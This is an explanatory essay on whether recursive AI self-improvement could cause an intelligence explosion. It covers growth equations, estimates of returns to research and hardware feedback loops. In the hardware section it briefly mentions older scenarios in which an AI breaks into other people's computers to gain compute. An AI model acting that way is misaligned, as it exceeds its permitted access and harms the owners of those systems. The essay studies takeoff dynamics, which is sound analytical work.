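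His simplest example is dA/dt = A log A. The starting value must be above 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and capability would not grow. From a start of 2, capability is 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It remains finite at every date because the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. The first doubling takes about 8 months, the next 5 and the next 3 and a half, and the ten-thousandth takes less than an hour. With r at 2, by contrast, each doubling takes half as long as the last (6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on), so infinitely many fit into one year.

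Felten overlooked this possibility. He argued that the growth of machine intelligence could not become infinite, and concluded that it could not be faster than exponential. This does not follow, because growth at a rate proportional to A log A is always finite and still outpaces any exponential.

A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. According to Ord, the inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured this equation partly for much the same reason and partly because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. But small changes to the equation change the kind of growth it produces. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back, and a small amount of duplicated work would push growth down towards the exponential. Ord says he would treat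 the case as a footnote if it depended on these equations alone.

### Generation time

All the equations so far assume that a gain in capability speeds up research at once, but an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord compares this process to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are too short for most listeners to notice, and a smooth curve describes them well enough. A step in AI development can last months or years. Ord calls the time taken by one pass around the feedback loop the generation time.

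The results depend heavily on generation time. When r is 2, capability reached infinity after one year in the earlier case. If each pass instead takes a year and adds the square of current capability, capability grows from 1 to 2 in the first year, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. This growth is super-exponential, but it can never reach infinity in a finite time, because only a finite number of passes fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

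The average doubling time in this example falls from a year during the first pass to about five weeks during the fifth. Doubling time depends on both how long a pass takes and how much it achieves. Here each pass takes the same time but achieves more, so the falling doubling time could mislead an observer into thinking that a singularity was close.

Ord's central theorem states when growth in such steps is singular. It requires two things:

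- The generation times must shrink so quickly that all of them together, however many passes there are, add up to a finite length of time.
- Capability must grow without bound as the passes continue.

Both conditions are necessary, and greatly exceeding one cannot make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the passes take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times add up to infinity, so growth is not singular, even if each pass multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. In the second, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to capability. The times have a finite sum but the additions do not, so capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

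A process that is not singular can be more alarming than a singular one, because it can be far more explosive over any period that people would live to see. "Singular" describes where a mathematical curve eventually goes. The generation times of the singular process here add up to about 100 years, and after the first 50 years its capability has risen by only about 69 units. In the other process, capability grows from 1 to a number with 620 digits in two years and one month.

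### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gave an early example of growth driven by ever shorter steps. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once artificial computer scientists were as numerous as human ones, there would be twice as many researchers, and the cost would halve every two years instead. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run more artificial scientists. In his equations, this community reaches infinite size in less than five years at the highest spending he considered, and in a little over 21 years at a hundredth of that spending.

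Ord expresses the idea as a series. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and the one after that takes three months. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... adds up to 4, so computing speed would become infinite after four years.

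With a minimum generation time, speed never becomes infinite. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings happen as before and bring speed to 16 times its starting level after three years and nine months. The fifth takes another three months, bringing speed to 32 times its starting level at year 4, when it would otherwise have become infinite. After that, growth is exponential, with speed increasing 16-fold every year and reaching 512 times its starting level at year 5.

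Solomonoff did not take his infinity literally either. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are no longer valid, and he thought the weak point in his was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price drops had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that his confidence in technologies not yet discovered was a matter of faith. He still thought it very likely that the effective size of the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold within about eleven years.

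Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a replacement for today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades, and improving the initial training of a model takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that feeds it instructions and connects it to tools, within seconds, but it would probably soon run out of improvements unless the model itself also changed. Similarly, the forum post *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) predicts that without new breakthroughs, language models will acquire deep skills at the pace of model releases, which is weeks to months, even though they generate text about a hundred times as fast as a person thinks. If so, such systems cannot achieve singular growth.

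### Acceleration, a fast exponential and a plateau

If generation times fall for a while and then stop falling, growth passes through several phases. Ord begins with the period in which people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. Once generations are as short as they can be, the growth rate stops rising and capability grows exponentially again, now at machine speed. Eventually it approaches some ceiling and levels off.

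Suppose each new generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, and automation gradually cuts the time per generation from a year to a month. At first, capability doubles every year. Once each generation takes a month, capability grows about 4,000-fold a year until it nears the ceiling. Super-exponential equations would describe only the period when generations were getting shorter.

This sequence assumes that each generation improves on the last by the same proportion, which Ord finds quite plausible. If each generation added a fixed amount instead, growth in the phase at machine speed would be linear. The ceiling could also be low, because an AI might run out of useful training data or reach the limits of its basic design before the acceleration had gone far, making the whole sequence a brief spurt. In an interview that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, Ord said that recursive self-improvement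 probably won't start an intelligence explosion.

Progress could become dangerously fast without any of these changes in the shape of growth. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, society would have to deal with a decade of AI progress every year. Ord gives this example to show that his doubts about singular growth are not a reason to think self-improvement is safe.

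### How the measure changes the curve

The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale of its vertical axis. In the 2018 post, Felten reported that the Elo ratings of the best chess programs, the standard measure of chess skill, had risen almost linearly for more than thirty years. Meanwhile, computing power had grown by about 60 percent a year, and the algorithms had improved at a similar rate. Felten suggested that designing machines might be like playing chess, so that exponential gains in the designer's intelligence would bring only linear gains in the intelligence of its designs. He calculated that, on this assumption, intelligence after T years would grow roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

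Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win 64 percent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. If a program gains 100 points a year, its Elo rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially and are more than 300 times better after ten years. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is best.

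The same conversion applies to Felten's forecast. If T log T describes intelligence on a logarithmic scale like Elo, the same history grows faster than any exponential on the corresponding odds scale. A straight line on a chart of ratings therefore cannot establish Felten's main concern, that a much more intelligent designer might be only slightly better at designing, though the conversion does not refute it either. A similar disagreement appears in a *Summary* of David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which says Bostrom suggested that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad replied that faster hardware had brought ever smaller gains in intelligence. The two may be describing the same machines on different scales.

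There is no agreed scale that could settle such disputes. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on AI benchmarks, argues that a test score can usually show that one model is better than another but not how many times better, so it cannot show whether progress is accelerating. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* proposes defining intelligence as the logarithm of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). On that definition, intelligence rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, and what other people call exponential progress is linear. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that if the people who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity are right, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially.

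Ord shows that singular growth is less sensitive to this choice. Taking the logarithm of a super-exponential curve can turn it into an exponential or something slower. But if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so researchers who disagree about whether to use logarithms should still agree about whether growth is singular.

The two measures stop agreeing when one has a maximum and the other does not. If a system makes 50 mistakes in every 100 hours of work, and engineers reduce that number by 10 each year, its average time between mistakes rises from 2 hours to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 hours. In the fifth year it becomes infinite, which means only that the system has stopped making mistakes at one kind of work.

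Ord applies this to a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. The measure could become infinite if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, even though that model might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. A longer time horizon also doesn't mean that a model produces its successor any sooner, so even a steep rise doesn't indicate that generation times are approaching zero.

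### What measurements can show

Even if researchers agreed on a scale and could track capability closely, they could not prove from measurements over a limited range that growth was singular. Ord describes an AI whose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability is finite at every date, even though rising growth rates mean a singularity under the usual equation.

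Small measurement errors matter too. In the table above, exponents of 1 and 1.1 give capabilities of 2.72 and 2.87 after one year. That gap is less than 6 percent, well within the error of any current test of AI capability, but only the curve with exponent 1.1 reaches infinity in year 10.

Slow growth so far does not rule out a later singularity either. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows with an exponent of 0.5, reaching 100 after 18 years. Researchers measuring it during that time would find strongly diminishing returns. If the exponent then changed to 2, perhaps because AI had taken over the last tasks that needed people, capability would reach infinity ten years later, even if growth did not suddenly speed up at the moment of the change. The earlier measurements would have been accurate, but whether growth is singular depends on how the loop behaves at every level of capability,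 including levels nobody has observed.

Ord still regards such measurements as evidence. An exponent above 1 over the observed range should make singular growth seem more likely, and an exponent below 1 less likely, especially if researchers also know whether the exponent is rising or falling. He also recommends tracking generation times, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their training stages take. Past generation times cannot prove how short future ones will be. But if engineers can identify a step, such as a training run or an experiment, that every version of the loop needs and that always takes some minimum time, they can rule out singular growth, however much each generation improves on the last.

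## Recursion: whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Each improvement in AI makes it a better researcher but uses up one of the easier discoveries. If research ability grows faster than the difficulty of further discoveries for many rounds, AI progress accelerates even without more staff or chips. If difficulty grows faster, progress slows unless people keep adding resources. The intelligence explosion argument depends more on this comparison than on anything else. For decades people had only analogies and anecdotes to judge it, and attempts to quantify it are recent.

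### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's induction relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in design ability. If a system that is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers can always design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

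Chalmers supported the thesis with a single example. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that small differences in ability mattered a great deal in the 1930s and still deny that they will matter as much after many rounds of self-improvement.

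The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but the example would still fail, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything and Turing may have been vastly better than an average person at designing computers. Thorstad is right that the example proves very little, which leaves the thesis unsupported but does not show that it is false.

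### The chain-reaction analogy

Yudkowsky, who calls the quantity in dispute "returns on cognitive reinvestment", compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is 0.5, a thousand splits cause 500 more, then 250, and the reaction dies out after about 2,000 in total. If k is slightly above 1, the reaction grows. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, k reached about 1.0006 and the output doubled roughly every two minutes, but with slightly less uranium k would have stayed below 1 and the reaction would have died out.

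The analogy shows how a small change in the strength of a feedback loop can completely change the result, but it is less helpful for predicting how that strength will change over time. One uranium atom is about as easy to split as another, so k stays nearly constant until the fuel runs low. Discoveries vary greatly in difficulty, and researchers tend to make the easy ones first, which pushes k down. Meanwhile, k may rise as AI takes over more of the work. So we could measure k accurately today and still not know what it will be in two years.

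*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models these influences separately in mathematical terms. Its "reproduction number" corresponds to k. It equals the amount by which a gain in capability could raise research productivity, multiplied by the fraction of that benefit that survives the development process, and divided by the amount by which the same gain makes further progress harder.

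Suppose a gain in capability could make a company's research 20 percent more productive, but half of that benefit is lost to checking the AI's work and fitting it into the next model. If the gain also makes further progress 12 percent harder, the reproduction number is 10/12, or 0.83, and the gain's effects fade. If better procedures then cut the loss to a quarter, the number rises to 15/12, or 1.25, and the effects grow from one generation to the next. The company has crossed the threshold without making its AI more capable. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that self-improvement is real but doubts, because of losses like these, that it leads to a fast takeoff.

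In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more compute speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number, because the easy discoveries also run out faster. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop sustains itself. Progress may also look ordinary for a while after the loop crosses the threshold. The time needed to develop a successor also limits growth. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a development cycle of six months, the effects of a gain can grow by at most 50 percent every six months, however much research a company does.

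The model also implies that two companies can sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.7. If they copy each other's methods, and each also gets 0.4 from the other's gains, the number for the pair is 1.1, but someone who examined only one company would miss this.

### How economists model research

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a model of research that separates growing difficulty from growing effort. Leaving out a constant, it is

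dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves. As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 41 percent more progress. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage growth that a given group of researchers can achieve. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down whenever β is above zero.

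β does seem to be above zero in most fields. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish near the surface go first, and cites figures from medicine. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Computer chips are another standard example. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and companies made up the difference with more researchers and money.

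The chip figures also show that ideas can get much harder to find while extra research still yields large gains. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over that period. An eighteenfold increase in effort is about four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the transistor count. Economists call this ratio the return to research, and in Jones's equation it equals λ/β.

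Estimates of AI progress can mislead if they ignore growth in effort. Bostrom suggested that AI systems had been doubling in intelligence every 18 months and assumed roughly constant effort, which would mean that each improvement had made the next one easier. Thorstad points out that the effort behind the hardware improvements was far from constant.

Chip technology had a return to research of five but did not explode, because better chips did not increase the number of chip designers. That number grew for other reasons, such as larger budgets. If AI replaced human researchers, L would grow in proportion to A, even on fixed chips. Progress would then accelerate if λ were larger than β, which is the same as a return to research above 1.

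### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates this return for AI software. It examines what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research and the stock of chips stayed the same.

The report introduces the problem using an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two copies and produce two papers a month. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and the total never exceeds 8 months. The tipping point is when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the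 last, which corresponds to a return of 1.

Nobody can observe fully automated research yet, so Forethought uses the record of human research. The most relevant data come from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI compared efficiency gains from 2012 to 2022 with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate of the return was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, Epoch's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

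Forethought then adjusts for what these figures leave out. Including improvements beyond training efficiency, such as better fine-tuning and ways to run a finished model faster, might double the return. It might double again because software progress gives AI new abilities as well as reducing the computing power that existing ones need. With these adjustments, the best guess is 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year to test their ideas. With fixed hardware, the best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2. Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" after full automation but that nobody can be confident either way.

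This conclusion depends heavily on the adjustments. Halving the image-recognition estimate to allow for fixed hardware gives 0.7, which means progress slows down. Doubling it again to account for just one of the neglected kinds of improvement gives 1.4, which means progress speeds up. Both adjustments are reasonable, but their sizes are informed guesses.

The estimates are more useful for showing how fast software could improve. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a return of 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. Forethought compares this very roughly to the current yearly progress of leading AI systems, which also benefit from more and better chips. Software could therefore improve a lot within a year even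 if the return is too low to sustain an explosion. The return must also eventually fall to zero as software nears the best that the hardware allows, and no one knows how far beyond the first automated researchers that limit lies.

### Loop strength as a product of elasticities

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, try to measure the loop as it is now, while people still do much of the research. They describe it as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Their loop has three links:

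- the return to research, which is how much algorithmic efficiency improves in the long run when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency improves.

Multiplying the three gives the strength of the loop. If it is above 1, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than 1 percent, and progress accelerates by itself. If it is 0.6, the same 1 percent improvement leads to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent including the first 1 percent. A loop below the threshold still multiplies the effect of human effort, as a pile of uranium with k below 1 multiplies neutrons from an outside source, but this growth lasts only as long as the staff and other outside inputs keep growing.

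Any of the links can weaken, so an acceleration may be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. The gains are substantial at first, but even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half. Some software also has little room for improvement. If the code that controls a chip already uses 50 percent of the chip's computing power, better code can at most double the speed. AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, so it could quickly exhaust those improvements and leave the rest to people.

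An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, but most of the economy depends on other abilities. An AI might find ever cheaper ways to train models while its ability to run a business improved slowly for lack of suitable data. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, with software, mathematics and similar fields advancing rapidly and messier ones slowly. They add that it could spread if an AI that was good only at optimisation discovered an algorithm that learns new subjects from very few examples.

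In the full model, better AI also earns revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. These economic loops could make progress accelerate even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. The paper leaves them out of its numerical estimate, partly because they are slower.

### The estimate of 0.6

To put numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past data, doubling an AI model's training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so 4.5 points per doubling corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5.

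They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has, by one estimate, tripled each year, and the research effort behind it seems to have tripled too, judging by the growth in staff and computing power at the leading companies. Gaining one point on the index takes roughly 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, and so roughly 15 percent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI useful enough to raise research effort by 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model made the company's research 15 percent more productive, the loop would just sustain itself.

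The actual figure is hard to find, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. They assume that AI did not speed up engineers at that time, since studies had not clearly found a speed-up and one influential study found that AI slowed programmers down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives about 9 percent per point, compounded, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

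This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, as the paper acknowledges, and its weakest part is the fourfold gain. Engineers estimated the gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. The estimate also came from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one whose score they used. Engineers' labour is only one input to research, so making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple the total research effort.

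These problems all suggest a weaker loop, but other uncertainties could make it stronger. The paper lists several published figures for some of its inputs, and the following table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| The paper's own figures | 0.6 |
| AI makes engineers 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as technical workers told METR in a survey | 0.14 to 0.28 |
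| Labour is a third of research effort, so the fourfold gain raises total effort by only about 60 percent | 0.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold | 1.2 |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers all of a model's development, not only its initial training. If it is right and everything else stays the same, the loop is already above the threshold. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would mean the return to research is lower. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months.

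The 9 percent is also an average over a period of rapid change. If AI doubled engineers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last 4 points would have raised productivity by 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of an extra point has probably been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

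They also describe a way to estimate the same link without surveys, using the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computing per task imply that each point on the index is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. If running AI accounted for a fifth of research spending, a point would raise total research effort by only 3 to 6 percent. For a point to raise it by 15 percent, running AI would have to account for at least half of spending. No leading company publishes this share, and the studies predate current models, but the calculation gives a reason to expect the loop to strengthen as companies spend more of their research budgets on running AI.

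### Objections from the history of research

Thorstad argues that predicting many rounds of accelerating improvement is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He says the problem itself gets harder, and that this would still be true if a machine worked on it. Even a small drop in research productivity each round compounds into a very large one over enough rounds.

All of this is true, but gains in research ability also accumulate over the rounds. In Forethought's example, progress accelerates even though every doubling is 50 percent harder than the last. Thorstad's argument is stronger against the full claim, that AI will end up as far above humans as humans are above mice. The available estimates of the return to research describe the past decade or so of software, so they provide little evidence about what research will be like after a thousandfold improvement.

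Like Felten, Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, and he adds weather prediction and protein folding as examples. Linear gains do not rule out this premise. The Epoch index also rises only linearly as compute grows exponentially, and the loop can still exceed 1 if each point on the index adds enough to research. The choice of scale does not affect this result. If a new scale makes capability appear to grow twice as fast, each unit on it adds half as much to research, so the product of the elasticities is unchanged.

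In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet noted that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he judged scientific progress to be roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and their budgets had grown exponentially. He also argued that intelligence depends heavily on surroundings such as culture and tools, so a better brain would not achieve much by itself.

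Science shows that more effort does not always bring proportionate results, but automated research might have a stronger feedback loop. An algorithm that halves the cost of running AI researchers can double their number the same week, while a discovery in physics does not create more physicists. Chollet's point about surroundings still applies, since those researchers would share the same chips and data.

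The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical, based on evidence from AI research itself. According to the newsletter Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. They also estimate an economic model of the feedback loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Every estimate discussed so far allows for this. The growing resources needed per unit show that β is above zero, but the loop fails only if β is larger than λ.

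### How much a million more AI researchers would add

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2, similar to the lower results in the table. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

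Naam's later article *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* disputes what other models assume about large numbers of AI researchers. In Forethought's example, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume an even larger effect, in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam replies that in experiments where many AI agents work on one hard problem, the benefit of adding agents shrinks quickly. In the clearest experiments with larger teams, each doubling of the number of agents adds at most a fixed amount to performance.

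Whether progress keeps accelerating can depend on the assumption that doubling the number of AIs doubles their research output. In one version of Forethought's example, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and the whole process finishes within 8 months. If each doubling of the number of AIs instead adds one paper a month to their total output, progress speeds up briefly and then slows permanently. The first six doublings of efficiency take 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.7, 2 and 2.5 months, and later ones take longer still.

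Experiments on a single problem are a doubtful guide to a whole research field. A thousand agents attempting the same proof will repeat one another's work, which may not happen if they are investigating different ways to improve a model. Naam accepts that output can grow in proportion to the number of agents when their jobs are independent. Large teams have also had major successes, such as when about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked together for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Naam replies that this result doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents contributed. A real self-improvement loop would also make each researcher better as well as adding more of them, and experiments that only add copies of the same model cannot measure the effect of better researchers.

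### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI research is about to change as suddenly as mathematics did. As quoted by Noahpinion, Patel points out that in 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that three years later it solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for generations. AI became superhuman at mathematics by trying very many approaches and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel thinks that the same strengths are useful in AI research, and that AI can practise it thousands of times because a computer can check the results. An automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

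The comparison is good evidence that AI may soon match the best human researchers, but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. Much of Patel's case is that patient searching will find many easy improvements that people have missed, and these can run out. Cunningham and colleagues list this possibility among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration, since AI working alone on an algorithm often seems to make quick gains and then stall. Results are also harder to check in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can verify a finished proof in minutes, but finding out whether a training method works for the largest models may require training one.

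Patel could still be right about the size of the first jump. If AI research contains as many overlooked ideas as mathematics apparently did, even a temporary spurt could improve AI a great deal.

### Why the estimates differ

Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 is an estimate of how strong the loop would be after AI had taken over all research, while the 0.6 of Cunningham and colleagues is an estimate of how strong it is now. Both estimates depend on the return to research, and they agree on it quite well, since Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 1, which falls within Forethought's range. The present loop is weaker mainly because people and experiments still account for most of the total research effort, so a better model adds only modestly to it.

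Some of the remaining disagreement comes from what researchers count as an input. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the number of researchers doubles, the return to research is 1.6. If the input is instead computing power, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year, the return over the same years is 0.9. The first figure implies that fully automated research would accelerate, and the second implies that it would slow down.

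Measures of progress differ just as much. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency applies to initial training, while estimates for all of development range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. One study found that algorithms for initial training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so past gains may have depended partly on growing compute.

The least certain assumption concerns how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce experiments, by designing them better and stopping the hopeless ones early, research effort could keep growing on a fixed stock of chips. If every new idea needs its own large experiment, extra researchers would mostly be waiting for computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from past prices and spending, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham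 and colleagues suggest that AI companies give some teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive with human staff, they propose varying the amount of AI labour instead. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

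## Hardware: how much computing power the argument needs

Better software could let an AI company run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but they would have to test their ideas on the same chips. Most estimates of the feedback loop ignore this limit or adjust for it only roughly. Even *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a mathematical model from October, covers only the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves shortages of compute for experiments and training to future research.

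### Three assumptions about chips

The hardware premise combines three assumptions, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

The chips already installed may be enough to support far more capable AI if the software improves, a possibility called a hardware overhang. It is plausible partly because training a model takes much more compute than running it. In 2025, Forethought estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. A company that trained the first AI able to do its researchers' jobs would therefore already own the hardware to run a very large workforce of AI researchers. But the first such systems may be slow. If an AI needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do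 the work of only a few thousand experts.

Another assumption is that the AI, or the company that owns it, can obtain more chips. The company could buy or rent them with the revenue from its products, and in older scenarios the AI breaks into other people's computers. This could happen quickly, but the gain is limited by the number of chips that already exist. A company with a tenth of the world's AI chips could increase its compute at most tenfold by acquiring all the rest. After that, it would have to wait for factories to make more.

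The last assumption is that AI can design better chips or build more of them. This would eventually allow much more growth, but chip factories take years to build. If software progress stalls on the existing chips, an intelligence explosion could still happen through hardware improvements, but more slowly.

### Feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes separate feedback loops for software, chip technology and chip production. The table gives their estimates, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), of how much each loop could increase effective compute before reaching physical limits. It also gives the chance that each loop alone could sustain accelerating progress once AI had taken over the work.

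| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Room for growth | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | About 12 | About 50% |
| Chip technology | All research at companies that design chips and chip-making machines | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | About 6 | About 65% |
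| Chip production | All the work of building and running chip factories, including mining | Years to build a factory | About 5 | About 80% |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate software work first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can record their own software work and train on it. Chip research is harder to automate because the researchers work outside AI companies, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production also requires advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

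The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can do everything needed to make robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many more, and any improvement in the robots speeds up production. Scarce raw materials could weaken the loop, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. With all three loops running, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of eventual acceleration at about 90 percent. Their figures, which they call very rough, do not account for regulation or war.

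On these estimates, a shortage of chips is more likely to delay an intelligence explosion than to prevent it. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find fairly plausible, software progress never accelerates on its own. AI improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 while it gradually takes over chip-making, and the doubling times fall to months or less only later. In another, software rapidly improves by a factor of about a thousand, then improves more slowly until better and more plentiful chips speed up progress again.

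### How Forethought estimated the room for growth

The estimates of room for growth come from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, describes as rough.

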